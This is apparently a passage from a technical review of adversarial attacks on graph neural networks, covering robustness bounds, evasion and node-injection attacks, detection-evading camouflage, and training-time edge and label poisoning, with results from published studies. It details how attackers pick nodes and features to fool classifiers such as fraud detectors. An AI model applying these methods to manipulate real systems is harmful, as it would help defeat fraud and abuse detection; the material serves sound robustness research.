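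*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* measures over-robustness by counting the edge changes a prediction withstands and calculating what fraction of them come after the right answer has changed. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with as many changes allowed as the node has neighbours, the fraction was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack, which links the node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Under Nettack, a stronger attack designed by Zügner and colleagues, it was 11.4%.

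Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, lowered the weak-attack figure to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy. A standard GNN takes features and edges as input but not the neighbours' known labels, so it lacks some of the evidence the Bayes classifier uses.

The Bayes classifier is unknown for real graphs, so the evidence of over-robustness there is only suggestive. In an inductive test on Cora-ML, the median node with a single neighbour kept its predicted class through more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they can't measure this directly. On the artificial graphs, they found that models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the comparison corrected for changes to a node's true class, while weak attacks could produce a different order. Existing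 comparisons that use strong attacks may therefore still be a fair guide to which model is better.

If a fraudster's fake links to an honest account lead the Bayes classifier to label it fraudulent, a GNN that gives the same label has made no error under this definition, even though the account is still honest. A classifier given only the altered graph cannot distinguish a forged neighbourhood from a real one with the same links, so someone has to catch the forgery before the data reach the model.

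Gosch and colleagues also prove that a model can be robust without losing accuracy when it classifies one newly added node. If the available models include a Bayes classifier, then minimising ordinary error together with both kinds of robustness error always yields a Bayes classifier. They leave open whether common GNNs can represent one.

### Generalisation bounds for dependent nodes

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on test data than on training data. As in an opinion poll, the average error over $m$ i.i.d. records is close to the true error, and the typical gap between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Linked nodes carry overlapping information, so $m$ of them may provide far less information than $m$ independent records. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) treats training nodes taken from a few graphs as more dependent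 than the same number taken from many.

One way around this is to treat the graph as fixed and only the choice of labelled nodes as random. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) traces this transductive approach to node classification to work by Oono and Suzuki in 2020. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transductive error bound that depends on the matrix of message weights and on how that matrix combines with the node features.

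*Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to attacks. It assumes that the edges are fixed and that an attacker may change every node's feature vector by up to $\varepsilon$. The paper bounds the gap between worst-case error on the unlabelled nodes and worst-case error on the labelled ones. Earlier estimates for adversarial learning fail here because message passing mixes the changes made at different nodes, so the worst case for one prediction depends on many records.

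For two classes, the main term of the bound is proportional to

$$Q_{m,n} \left(\sqrt{2k \log 2} + 1\right) \left(\|S\|_\infty\, \omega\right)^k \left(B\,\|X\| + \varepsilon\, s\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of layers and $\omega$ is a limit on the size of the weight matrices. $Q_{m,n}$ depends only on the number of labelled nodes, $m$, and the total number of nodes, $n$. $S$ is again the matrix of weights that nodes use to pass messages, and $\|S\|_\infty$ is its largest row sum, which is the largest total weight that any node gives to its inputs. $\|X\|$ measures the size of the features, $B$ is a constant, and the factor $s$ can grow with the number of features. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula reduces to a bound for clean data.

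The factor raised to the power $k$ can dominate all the others. In a two-layer network on a graph whose degrees range from 1 to 100, $\|S\|_\infty$ contributes a factor of $101^2$, or 10,201, for plain sums, at most 100 for GCN weights, and 1 for the mean. Weight size and the message matrix also determine the sensitivity bound of Di Giovanni and colleagues, so networks in which a single change can strongly affect other nodes also have weaker guarantees on unseen labels. Each extra layer amplifies the perturbation further unless the weights or the message matrix are small enough to offset it.

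The factor $s$ depends on how the attacker's limit relates to the limit on the weights. If the attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, penalising the sum of the absolute weights keeps $s$ at 1, however many features there are.

Wen and colleagues tested these predictions on six datasets, including Cora and ogbn-arxiv, by measuring the gap between accuracy on attacked training nodes and accuracy on attacked test nodes. The gap shrank when they reduced the number of features, penalised large weights or normalised by degree. It grew with depth at first, then levelled off or fell. They attribute this later change to over-smoothing, the tendency of deep networks to give all nodes similar vectors. GCNII, which feeds part of the first layer's output into every later layer, tended to have a smaller gap than the other deep networks.

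A model that does equally badly on both sets has no gap, so a small gap doesn't imply a low error rate. Wen and colleagues say they altered the test nodes only after training, to avoid the memorisation problem. The problem remains, because the clean test nodes are still in the training graph. However, their training objective leaves out pseudo-labels, which were the main source of the misleading gains in the earlier evaluations.

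The theory also assumes that the labelled nodes are a random sample of the graph. Fraud labels do not fit this assumption because investigators do not choose accounts at random. The bound also does not cover accounts that join later or attacks that change edges. *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* addresses new nodes when the training data come from one large graph. According to that paper, earlier theory mostly dealt with whole graphs as separate examples, transductive tasks, or nodes from many graphs.

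### One graph must serve every prediction

Wen and colleagues compute the worst case separately for each node, so the attacker may choose one set of false features to mislead the prediction for B and a different set for D. This makes their worst case more pessimistic than a real attack on many predictions, which has to work with one altered graph. Günnemann calls such an attack global, and an attack on a single node's prediction local.

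In the five-node example, suppose an attacker controls only A's score and wants the one-layer system to flag B but not A. Raising B's output above 0.9 requires a score above 3.6 at A, which also puts A's own output above 1.8, so the system flags A too. The attacker can easily achieve either aim alone, but not both. With a per-record classifier, changing one account's score never interferes with what the attacker wants for another.

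*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) proves stronger guarantees by using such conflicts and the fact that an attacker must divide a limited budget among separate receptive fields. On CiteSeer, this raised the average number of feature changes certified as harmless from 7 to 351.

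## What someone who controls a few nodes can change at prediction time

In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses which nodes to alter or add, what to change about them, and how large the changes can be before they are easy to notice.

### The attacker's problem

Zügner and colleagues wrote these choices as an optimisation problem, which their attack, Nettack, solves approximately. Suppose the model currently puts a target node $t$ in class $c_0$, and let $p_{\hat G}(t,c)$ be the probability that it gives to class $c$ on the altered graph $\hat G$. The attacker wants

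$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \; \max_{c \neq c_0} \left[ \log p_{\hat G}(t, c) - \log p_{\hat G}(t, c_0) \right]$$

The expression in brackets is negative while the model predicts $c_0$, and the attack succeeds when it becomes positive. $\Phi(G)$ is again the set of altered graphs within the budget. In Nettack, each changed feature or edge uses one unit of the budget, and every change must involve a node the attacker controls.

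There are far too many altered graphs to try them all. Nettack therefore trains a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for the GCN with two layers and no ReLUs, and repeatedly makes whichever single change raises the expression most. If the features record which words a paper contains, adding word $i$ to node $u$ changes the surrogate's version of the expression by

$$[S^2]_{tu}\,(W_{ic} - W_{ic_0})$$

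$S$ is the matrix of GCN message weights and $W$ is the matrix of the surrogate's trained weights. The first factor adds up the two-step paths between $u$ and $t$, so it depends only on the graph. The second is how much more the word counts towards $c$ than towards $c_0$, which depends only on the trained weights. For a given wrong class, an attacker can therefore rank the nodes and the words separately. Someone who knows the graph can pick good nodes without seeing the model, although the separation is only approximate in a network with ReLUs.

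### Changing the target or its neighbours

A direct attack changes the target node itself, while an influencer attack changes only other nodes. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the chosen targets correctly before any attack, 67% after an influencer attack through five neighbours, and 1% after a direct attack. The figures for CiteSeer were 88%, 62% and 2%.

Zügner and colleagues measured these accuracies after retraining the GCN on the altered graph, so some of the harm came through the retrained weights. They saw the same pattern when they attacked fixed models on Cora-ML, with direct attacks succeeding on almost every target and influencer attacks succeeding less often.

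A node's larger influence on itself can't explain so wide a gap. In the two-layer version of the five-node example, B's own score has a weight of 0.33 in B's output and A's score has a weight of 0.19, a difference of less than a factor of two. But a direct attacker can also give the target new neighbours. The budget was the target's degree plus two, enough for false neighbours to outnumber the real ones. Gosch and colleagues showed on synthetic graphs that adding that many edges to another class can change the correct answer, so in some of Nettack's successes the model may have been right to change its prediction. The choice of neighbours also mattered, since random links to nodes of other classes left 61% of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified.

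This budget also makes the results by degree hard to interpret. After a direct attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with more than a hundred. The attacker could make over a hundred changes for each hub, so the similar accuracies don't show that hubs are almost as fragile as sparsely connected nodes.

All these attacks assumed that the attacker knew the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only the part around the target. Direct attacks still did considerable damage when the attacker knew 10% of the graph, while influencer attacks needed knowledge of about 75% and more changes.

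### Changing one existing record

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker much less control. The attacker could change only the features of one node and usually could not choose which node. The researchers trained a two-layer GCN once, left it fixed and attacked each test node separately. The attack computes how the model's error on the target responds to each feature of the attacker's node, changes the features that affect the error most, and repeats this up to 20 times.

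The table gives test accuracy in percent, from the paper's 2022 revision. It covers the citation networks and a graph of Twitter users, whom the model classifies as hateful or not.

| Node whose features change | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| A random node within two steps | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| A random node that is not a direct neighbour | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
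| Two random nodes | 67.8 | 42.2 | 69.9 | 84.8 |
| A node chosen by gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| The neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

A manipulated node does less damage the farther it is from the target node, as the random-walk theorem predicts. On Cora, manipulating a random node within reach of the target lowers the model's accuracy by 9 points, but by only 4 if the node is at least two steps away. Finkelshtein and colleagues also trained eight-layer networks, in which the damage shrank with distance up to about four steps and then levelled off.

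The damage depends on how many neighbours the target and the attacking node each have. The attack does the most damage on CiteSeer, where a node has 2.7 neighbours on average, and a randomly chosen attacking node does the least on Twitter, where the average is 45.6. Yet on Twitter, changing a well-chosen neighbour does far more harm than changing the target itself. GCN weights probably explain this. In one layer, a node with 45.6 neighbours has a weight of about 0.02 in its own update, while a neighbour linked only to that node has a weight of about 0.10. An attacker can pick the neighbour with the fewest links without access to the model, and on the three citation networks this worked better than picking by gradient.

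Sum aggregation lacks this dilution. In the same experiment on Cora, a random attacker cut GIN's accuracy from 57.7% to 14.9%. That GIN was much less accurate than the GCN even before the attack, so the aggregator may not be the only cause of the drop.

Finkelshtein and colleagues meant to change fewer words than an average record contains, so that the attack would not be noticeable. On Cora they allowed 14 changed words, against an average of about 19 per paper. On Twitter, however, their listed defaults allow changes to 1,000 words, against an average of 520, and each word's frequency can change by about eleven times its typical value. The fall from 89.1% to 53.9% on Twitter therefore required changes large enough to stand out. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of almost ten points over five runs and a test set of 249 users.

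The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that an attacker can force any target into a chosen class. An attacker using a random node could force a specific wrong label on 9.1% of targets on Cora and 21.6% on CiteSeer. Using the neighbour with the fewest links raised these rates to 17.0% and 30.9%.

The damage also depends on what the false record contains. Replacing the attacker node's features with zeros lowered accuracy on PubMed from 78.5% to 77.8%, while the computed change lowered it to 74.3%. Computing such a change requires gradients from the model or from an approximate copy. Finkelshtein and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can query a deployed model, train a copy on its predictions and use the copy to design the attack.

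They also let the attacker add or remove a single edge instead of changing features. When the attacker chose the best edge in the graph, accuracy fell to 29.7% on Cora and 15.3% on PubMed, but only to 82.0% on Twitter, where one more neighbour among 46 makes little difference. Probably only a small part of the drop comes from edges that changed a node's correct class, since a single added edge seldom did so on Gosch and colleagues' synthetic graphs.

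### Choosing nodes without seeing the model

An attacker with a few bot accounts often wants to disrupt as many predictions as possible. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies this goal for an attacker who can see the graph but not the model's weights or predictions. The attacker may alter 1% of the nodes, but none of the 10% with the highest degree, because well-connected accounts such as celebrities' are hard to hijack.

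Under the same assumptions as the random-walk theorem, they show that the expected harm from altering node $u$ is proportional to

$$I_u = \sum_{t} [M^k]_{tu}$$

where $[M^k]_{tu}$ is the probability that a $k$-step random walk from $t$ ends at $u$. This is the total influence that leaves $u$. In the two-layer example it is 1.32 for B and D, 0.94 for C, and 0.71 for A and E.

Choosing the nodes with the highest scores raised the model's loss as expected, but the number of wrong predictions soon stopped growing. High-scoring nodes often lie close together and affect the same targets, and further changes to a prediction that is already wrong don't add to the number of errors. Ma and colleagues therefore choose one node at a time, exclude its neighbours, and stop counting the targets it strongly influences. In the five-node example, choosing B first would rule out A, C and D, so the second choice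 would be E.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two-layer GCNs on three datasets and of a seven-layer jumping-knowledge network on Cora.

| Nodes altered | Cora, GCN | CiteSeer, GCN | PubMed, GCN | Cora, seven layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 75.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| Random | 81.3 | 71.3 | 82.0 | 68.8 |
| Highest degree allowed | 78.2 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 60.7 |
| Highest score | 79.5 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 71.2 |
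| Highest score, corrected for overlap | 78.5 | 65.1 | 77.3 | 52.7 |

The correction matters most in the deep network, where each altered node reaches many targets and the overlap is large. Without it, choosing nodes by the score did worse there than choosing them at random. For a two-layer GCN on Cora, choosing the best-connected available nodes worked just as well.

In this experiment, the attacker chooses nodes without access to the model but uses it to choose which features to change. Ma and colleagues averaged the real model's gradients over all nodes and altered the 2% of features with the largest averages. They argue that someone who knows the subject could guess these features, but they did not test this.

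In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) train a linear surrogate on the target graph instead of using the real model in this way. They use the surrogate to choose nodes and features together. For each candidate node and each nearby target, they calculate the feature change that pushes the target furthest towards another class. Because the surrogate is linear, each feature moves to the top or bottom of its permitted range, and the attack keeps the most effective changes. A candidate's score is the number of targets it can push into the same wrong class. Its false record combines the changes that recur most often across those targets.

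By changing 2% of the features on 1% of nodes, this attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 86.3% to 67.6% on Cora and from 85.0% to 61.1% on PubMed. On the full Reddit graph, which has 232,965 posts, changing 5% of the features on 0.1% of nodes lowered the GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%. A GAT's accuracy on the same graph fell from 93.4% to 16.4%, though with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. The Reddit features have no natural limits, so Yang and colleagues let each one move to the highest or lowest value found anywhere in the data. They suspect this wide range explains the large drop.

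They also reran the attack of Ma and colleagues, computing the feature changes with 20 substitute models instead of the real one. On PubMed, the GCN's accuracy was 82.1% after this attack, slightly higher than the 81.3% after attacking random nodes, so the attack's advantage in the original experiment may depend on the set-up. The new attack needs no access to the model, but it needs the graph, the features and enough labels to train a surrogate. A social network's operator has all of these, while an outsider may have only part of the graph.

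### Adding a new node

Changing someone else's record requires breaking into an account or a database, but almost anyone can open a new account. In node injection, the attacker adds nodes and links them to existing ones without changing the original records. If someone adds a node linked to B in the five-node example, B's one-layer output becomes the mean of five scores, so the system flags B when the new node's score exceeds 4.5.

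A GCN gives a new node attached to the target more weight than an established neighbour, because the new node has no other links. At a typical PubMed node, the new node's weight in one layer would be about 0.28, against 0.17 for a neighbour of average degree. When Finkelshtein and colleagues attached one new node directly to each PubMed target, accuracy fell to 10.1%. They give no limit on the new node's features, so this result is not directly comparable with those of their other attacks.

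Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, attack a GCN by adding one node with one edge and optimising the node's features and link together. The new node's features must stay within the range of the existing ones or, where features are words, the node may contain no more words than the longest existing record. After the attack, the GCN misclassified 100% of nodes on Reddit, 98.60% on ogbn-products (a graph of Amazon products bought together) and 94.98% on CiteSeer.

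The attack raised the GCN's misclassification rate on test nodes by roughly 92, 78 and 73 percentage points, from 8%, 21% and 22%. Limiting the new node on CiteSeer to an average number of words reduced the misclassification rate to 86.97%. By comparison, a new node with features copied from a random existing node raised the rate by only a few percentage points.

The Reddit and Amazon graphs in this experiment were also unusually sparse. Tao and colleagues kept a random sample of about 10,000 connected nodes from each, which removed most of those nodes' neighbours. The average degree in their Reddit sample is 3.7, while the full graph has about 50 edges per node, according to Yang and colleagues. A single added node would have much less influence among that many neighbours.

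Optimising each attack separately is slow, so Tao and colleagues also trained a neural network to generate the false node directly, about 500 times faster. The generated nodes made a GCN misclassify 99.90% of test nodes on Reddit and 98.76% on ogbn-products. The team then designed false nodes using a GCN and tried them on a GAT that the attacker had never queried. The GAT misclassified 94.60% of nodes on Reddit, but only 36.49% on CiteSeer, where its error rate without an attack was already 21.09%. The attack transferred well when features could take any value in a range, and much less well when each feature recorded whether a word was present.

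An injected node can do damage even if its own record is blank. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, add nodes whose features are all zero and which serve only to connect existing nodes. If $S$ holds the message weights of the original graph and $B$ the weights between old and new nodes, two linear layers apply the square of the enlarged matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} S & B \\ B^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} S^2 + BB^\top & SB \\ B^\top S & B^\top B \end{pmatrix}$$

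The new nodes contribute no features, so the existing nodes' outputs change only through the term $BB^\top$, which carries information from one existing node to another through a new node. Kohli and Sikdar prove that, within a limit on the size of $B$, the total change is largest when each new node's link weights are proportional to the leading eigenvector of a matrix that compares the existing nodes' vectors with one another.

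Their attacker needs neither gradients nor a surrogate, and estimates this eigenvector from the model's outputs for all nodes after a single query. But the basic attack is allowed to link a new node to every existing node, with any real number as a weight, which an ordinary new account could not do. It maximises the total change in the outputs and cannot steer that change towards a particular prediction. Kohli and Sikdar report that accuracy fell consistently on several tasks, but add that filtering the input graph substantially reduces the worst effects.

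### Avoiding detection

A budget limits the number of changes but not how odd they look, so Nettack applies two tests to each change. The first rejects a change that noticeably alters the graph's distribution of degrees (the number of links each node has). The second allows a new word only if it has often appeared with words the node already contains. Without these tests, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. It still succeeded with the tests in place, when it chose words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" for the neural-network papers. But the degree test covers the whole graph, so a single node can double its links without much effect on the test's result.

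Injected nodes are easier to spot. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) first proves that, for a linear GNN without defences, the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best attack that modifies existing nodes. For each false edge that a modifying attacker would add between $u$ and $v$, the injecting attacker can place a new node between them, give it features that have the same effect on $u$, and then adjust those features to do more damage. The proof counts one new node as one changed edge, although the node adds two edges and a feature vector.

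This freedom also makes the new node conspicuous, because its features become less and less like the target's as the attack optimises them. A defender can therefore delete edges between nodes with dissimilar features, such as a cosine similarity of zero or below. If the nodes are papers described by their words, this removes edges between papers with no word in common. Chen and colleagues found that this simple pruning left injection attacks with little or no effect, while attacks that modified existing nodes still changed some predictions.

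Their reply on the attacker's behalf is to make similarity part of the objective. They measure how well a node $u$ fits its neighbourhood by

$$h_u = \cos\left(x_u,\; \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(j)}}\right)$$

where $x_u$ is the node's feature vector. The attacker then maximises the damage plus a constant times the average $h_u$ of the injected nodes. A larger constant hides the nodes better but leaves less freedom to do harm. In tests with 38 defence models on six benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report that attacks with this term got past the similarity filters and did more damage than earlier injection attacks.

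These camouflaged attacks are also a fairer test of a model, because a new neighbour that resembles the target gives little reason to change the target's class. If the prediction changes, the model is more likely to be wrong.

### When the features must come from text

In many of these graphs, the features summarise a piece of writing, such as an abstract, a post or a product description. An attacker on a real platform can submit only text, which the operator's software converts into numbers. Finkelshtein and colleagues point out that this doesn't prevent the attack if the features are word counts, because adding or removing words produces the required vector. If the features are an average of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), a small change to a few entries may not correspond to any text. The researchers therefore rebuilt the Twitter features from the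 original posts, using the 10,000 most frequent words.

Most injection experiments do not include this precaution. Tao and colleagues attacked Reddit and Amazon features that are word vectors, and allowed any values within the observed range. Their rates of 100% and 98.60% are better read as what an attacker could achieve by writing numbers directly into the database. An attacker who has to publish a post might achieve much less.

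*Intruding with Words* (2024) tests injection with actual text. It compares three ways of producing the text and finds that attacks get weaker as the text gets more readable. The best of the three, WTGIA, is a compromise between readability and attack strength. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) uses large language models to write the text, for attackers who can't see inside the target model.

*Intruding with Words* reports that defenders can effectively counter these attacks by switching to a different text embedding (the method that converts text into numbers) or by having a large language model make the predictions. An attacker who designs a post for one embedding therefore has to know or guess which embedding the defender uses.

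## What changes when the model is trained on manipulated nodes

A false record that is in the graph during training can do harm through the shared weights, far beyond the reach of message passing.

### One training step

Suppose the one-layer version of the five-node example has one trained weight, $w$, which multiplies each node's mean. The threshold is still 0.9. All five accounts are fraudulent and have a score of 1, but investigators have labelled only B as fraudulent ($y_B = 1$). With $w = 1$, every output is 1, and the system correctly flags all five.

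Training reduces the squared error at B, $\frac{1}{2}(w\,m_B - y_B)^2$, where $m_B$ is the mean at B. The gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$(w\,m_B - y_B)\, m_B$$

and each training step subtracts 0.1 times this gradient from $w$. With correct data the gradient is 0, so $w$ stays at 1. Now suppose someone raises A's score from 1 to 9 before training. B's mean becomes (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, the gradient becomes (3 − 1) × 3 = 6, and one step lowers $w$ to 0.4.

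| Node | Steps from A | Mean | Output before the step | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The system no longer flags C, D or E, even though A is outside their one-layer receptive fields. Further training steps lower $w$ to 1/3. If someone then corrects A's score without retraining, every output is 1/3 and the system flags nobody.

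A has no label in this example. It affects training because B, which does have a label, includes A's score in its mean. In general, the gradient is a sum over the set of labelled nodes, $V_L$:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{v \in V_L} \frac{\partial \ell(f_v, y_v)}{\partial f_v} \cdot \frac{\partial f_v}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\ell$ is the error at one node. Since $f_v$ depends on $v$'s whole receptive field, an unlabelled node can poison training if at least one labelled node lies within $k$ steps. Otherwise, its features have no effect on the weights in ordinary supervised training. Self-training removes this protection because it also trains on pseudo-labels.

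Now suppose all five scores are correct but someone changes B's label to 0. The gradient is then 1, and repeated steps push $w$ to 0, so the system flags nobody. The label enters only the error at B, because a standard GNN does not pass labels along edges. But the gradient multiplies that error by B's mean, which includes the scores of A, C and D, so training associates the whole neighbourhood's data with the wrong class.

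A single wrong label matters most when few nodes are labelled. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) took a 93-node subgraph of Cora-ML with 19 labelled training nodes and tried every possible change to a single label. The worst change lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%, averaged over ten random splits.

### Planning an attack through the training process

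To poison a graph effectively, an attacker has to predict how training on the altered data will affect the model. This is the nested, or bilevel, optimisation problem that Günnemann describes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) solves it approximately by differentiating through the entire training process.

Each step of gradient descent, with step size $\alpha$, computes new weights from the old ones and the graph:

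$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(G))$$

The attacker can therefore calculate how a small change to $G$ alters $\theta_1$, how both changes alter $\theta_2$, and so on up to the final weights $\theta_T$. The result is the meta-gradient, the rate at which the attacker's objective after training changes with each entry of the graph:

$$\nabla_G^{\text{meta}} = \nabla_f L_{\text{atk}} \cdot \left[\nabla_G f_{\theta_T}(G) + \nabla_{\theta} f_{\theta_T}(G) \cdot \nabla_G \theta_T\right]$$

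The two terms in brackets are the two channels of harm again, through the inputs and through the weights.

An edge is either present or absent, so the attack changes one whole edge at a time rather than following the gradient in small steps. It uses the meta-gradient to rank every possible addition and deletion, makes the highest-ranked change, retrains from new random weights and repeats. On Cora-ML, changing 5% of the edges takes about 400 rounds, each with 100 training steps. The attacker runs these rounds on a simplified GCN similar to Nettack's surrogate, so they don't need access to the real model.

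The attack aims to make the model misclassify the test nodes, but the attacker doesn't know their labels either. The strongest version of the attack predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, as in self-training, and maximises the model's error on these pseudo-labels. Giving the attacker the true test labels instead did not make the attack consistently stronger.

The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on graphs with 5% of their edges changed. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs with two classes.

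| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Random changes that mix the classes | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Gradient that treats the weights as fixed | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Meta-gradient | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The third attack computes a gradient after training but ignores how the graph affected the weights. It did almost no harm on the two citation networks, so most of the meta-gradient's advantage there probably comes from accounting for how the graph affects training. On CiteSeer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a classifier that ignored the edges.

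About 71% of the meta-gradient's changes on Cora-ML were new edges between nodes of different classes. The random attack in the second row uses the true labels to add edges only between classes and delete them only within classes, but it does much less harm. Zügner and Günnemann could not explain what made their chosen edges so destructive. The new edges did not clearly differ from existing edges in how central they were to the network or in the degrees of the nodes they joined.

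This attacker can see the whole graph and change edges anywhere in it, which few outsiders could do. When Zügner and Günnemann limited the attacker's view to 30% of the nodes and allowed changes to 10% of the edges, the GCN's error on Cora-ML still rose to 21.2%. On CiteSeer, the error was 28.7%, almost the same as without an attack. An outsider might find it easier to add nodes before training. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes a method that adds fake nodes, links them to existing ones and gives them labels.

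### The same false edges before and after training

Zügner and Günnemann also compared poisoning with evasion using the same changes to the graph. They altered 25% of the edges of Cora-ML (about 2,000). They trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the altered graph, then tested each set on both graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Graph used for prediction | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the altered graph |
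|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85 | 52 |
| Altered | 83 | 40 |

The false edges lower accuracy by 2 percentage points as an evasion attack and by 45 as a poisoning attack. Most of the 45-point loss remains even if the operator restores the original graph before making predictions, because the model still uses the weights it learned from the manipulated graph.

The comparison understates how much harm evasion can do, because the edges were chosen to disrupt training. Edges chosen to attack a fixed model can do far more harm, as Nettack showed. Still, the experiment shows that a test on a fixed model can miss nearly all of the harm that the same data would do in training.

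### Changing labels with label propagation

In many systems, volunteers, paid workers or automated rules supply the training labels, and some of these sources may be malicious. Lingam and colleagues point out that a false label is harder to spot on a graph than on a photograph, which a person can check by looking. Yet *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) describes label poisoning on graphs as underexplored. It distinguishes these attacks, in which someone picks the most damaging labels to change, from random label errors.

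In 2022, Liu, Huang and Yi, in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, proposed a way to pick them without modelling the neural network at all. They relied on an earlier proof that some GNNs, which keep message passing separate from the processing of features, are equivalent to label propagation followed by training on the propagated labels. Label propagation predicts the unknown labels directly from the known ones:

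$$\hat y_u = \bar A\, y_l$$

where $y_l$ holds the known labels and the matrix $\bar A$ determines how much each of them counts at each unlabelled node. The attack calculates how strongly the prediction error responds to each known label, selects the labels with the largest response, and changes them all to the same class. It then repeats the calculation once with the altered labels.

The attacker can compute $\bar A$ from the edges or from the similarity between feature vectors, for instance $\exp(-\gamma \|x_i - x_j\|^2)$ for nodes $i$ and $j$. With feature similarity, the attacker doesn't need to know the graph. Liu and colleagues report that this version worked about as well as those that used the edges, and that the false labels also harmed GAT and GraphSAGE.

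The method encodes classes as whole numbers and measures the squared difference between them, so confusing class 0 with class 5 counts as a larger error than confusing it with class 1. This is a weakness because the numbers only name the classes, yet renumbering them could change which labels the attack selects.

### Why earlier tests misjudged label attacks

Lingam and colleagues re-examined this attack and others and found six flaws in how researchers had tested them:

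- The validation set, which the operator uses to choose a model's settings, was much larger than the training set, for example 500 nodes against 140.
- The studies did not report how much results varied between random splits of the data.
- They tested only models without any defence.
- The training set contained the same number of nodes from every class, unlike the graph as a whole.
- The operator kept default settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers had tuned on clean labels.
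- The validation labels were all correct.

Some of these flaws made the attacks look stronger than they were. When Lingam and colleagues drew training nodes at random instead of balancing the classes, some attacks became up to 17 points weaker. Trying just 20 combinations of settings also recovered much of the lost accuracy. With that tuning, the attack of Liu and colleagues did no more harm than random changes at two of the budgets tested on Cora-ML, 5% and 15% of labels.

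The clean validation set made the attacks look weaker than they were. An operator who had clean labels could train on them and ignore the poisoned ones, so the realistic assumption is that the attacker may have altered any label. Every attack became stronger when the validation labels were poisoned too. After all the corrections, one earlier attack on Cora-ML was still about 9 points weaker on average than in the original set-up. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), a preliminary version of the study, had reported differences of up to 19 points.

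Lingam and colleagues then designed a stronger attack. They replace the GCN with a linear regression on features that have gone through two rounds of neighbourhood averaging. The prediction for test node $i$ is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with a weight $Q_{ij}$ for training node $j$. Changing $j$'s label from class $p$ to class $q$ changes the total score that test nodes give to their correct classes by

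$$\sum_{i:\, y_i = q} Q_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i:\, y_i = p} Q_{ij}$$

Changing a label does the most damage when the node has a lot of weight in predictions for its own class and little in predictions for the other. The effects of several changes add up, so once the new classes are fixed, the attacker can calculate the effect of changing each training node's label and pick the nodes with the most negative values. $Q_{ij}$ depends on the averaged features of nodes $i$ and $j$ and of the other training nodes. It can therefore be large even if no path connects $i$ and $j$, which also shows why the $k$-step limit doesn't apply to poisoning.

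The table shows percent accuracy on ogbn-arxiv when an attacker changes between 1% and 5% of the training labels. In the last row, the attack uses the linear method and only swaps labels between two classes.

| Labels changed | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.1 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| At the nodes with the most neighbours | 66.6 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| By the attack of Liu and colleagues | 67.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
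| By the linear method | 64.3 | 62.2 | 48.2 |

Random changes to about 4,500 labels hardly affected accuracy, while chosen changes to the same number lowered it by almost 19 points more. The ranking depends on the data, however. On CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes, altering 30% of the labels left accuracy at 31.7% with Liu and colleagues' attack and 51.3% with random changes.

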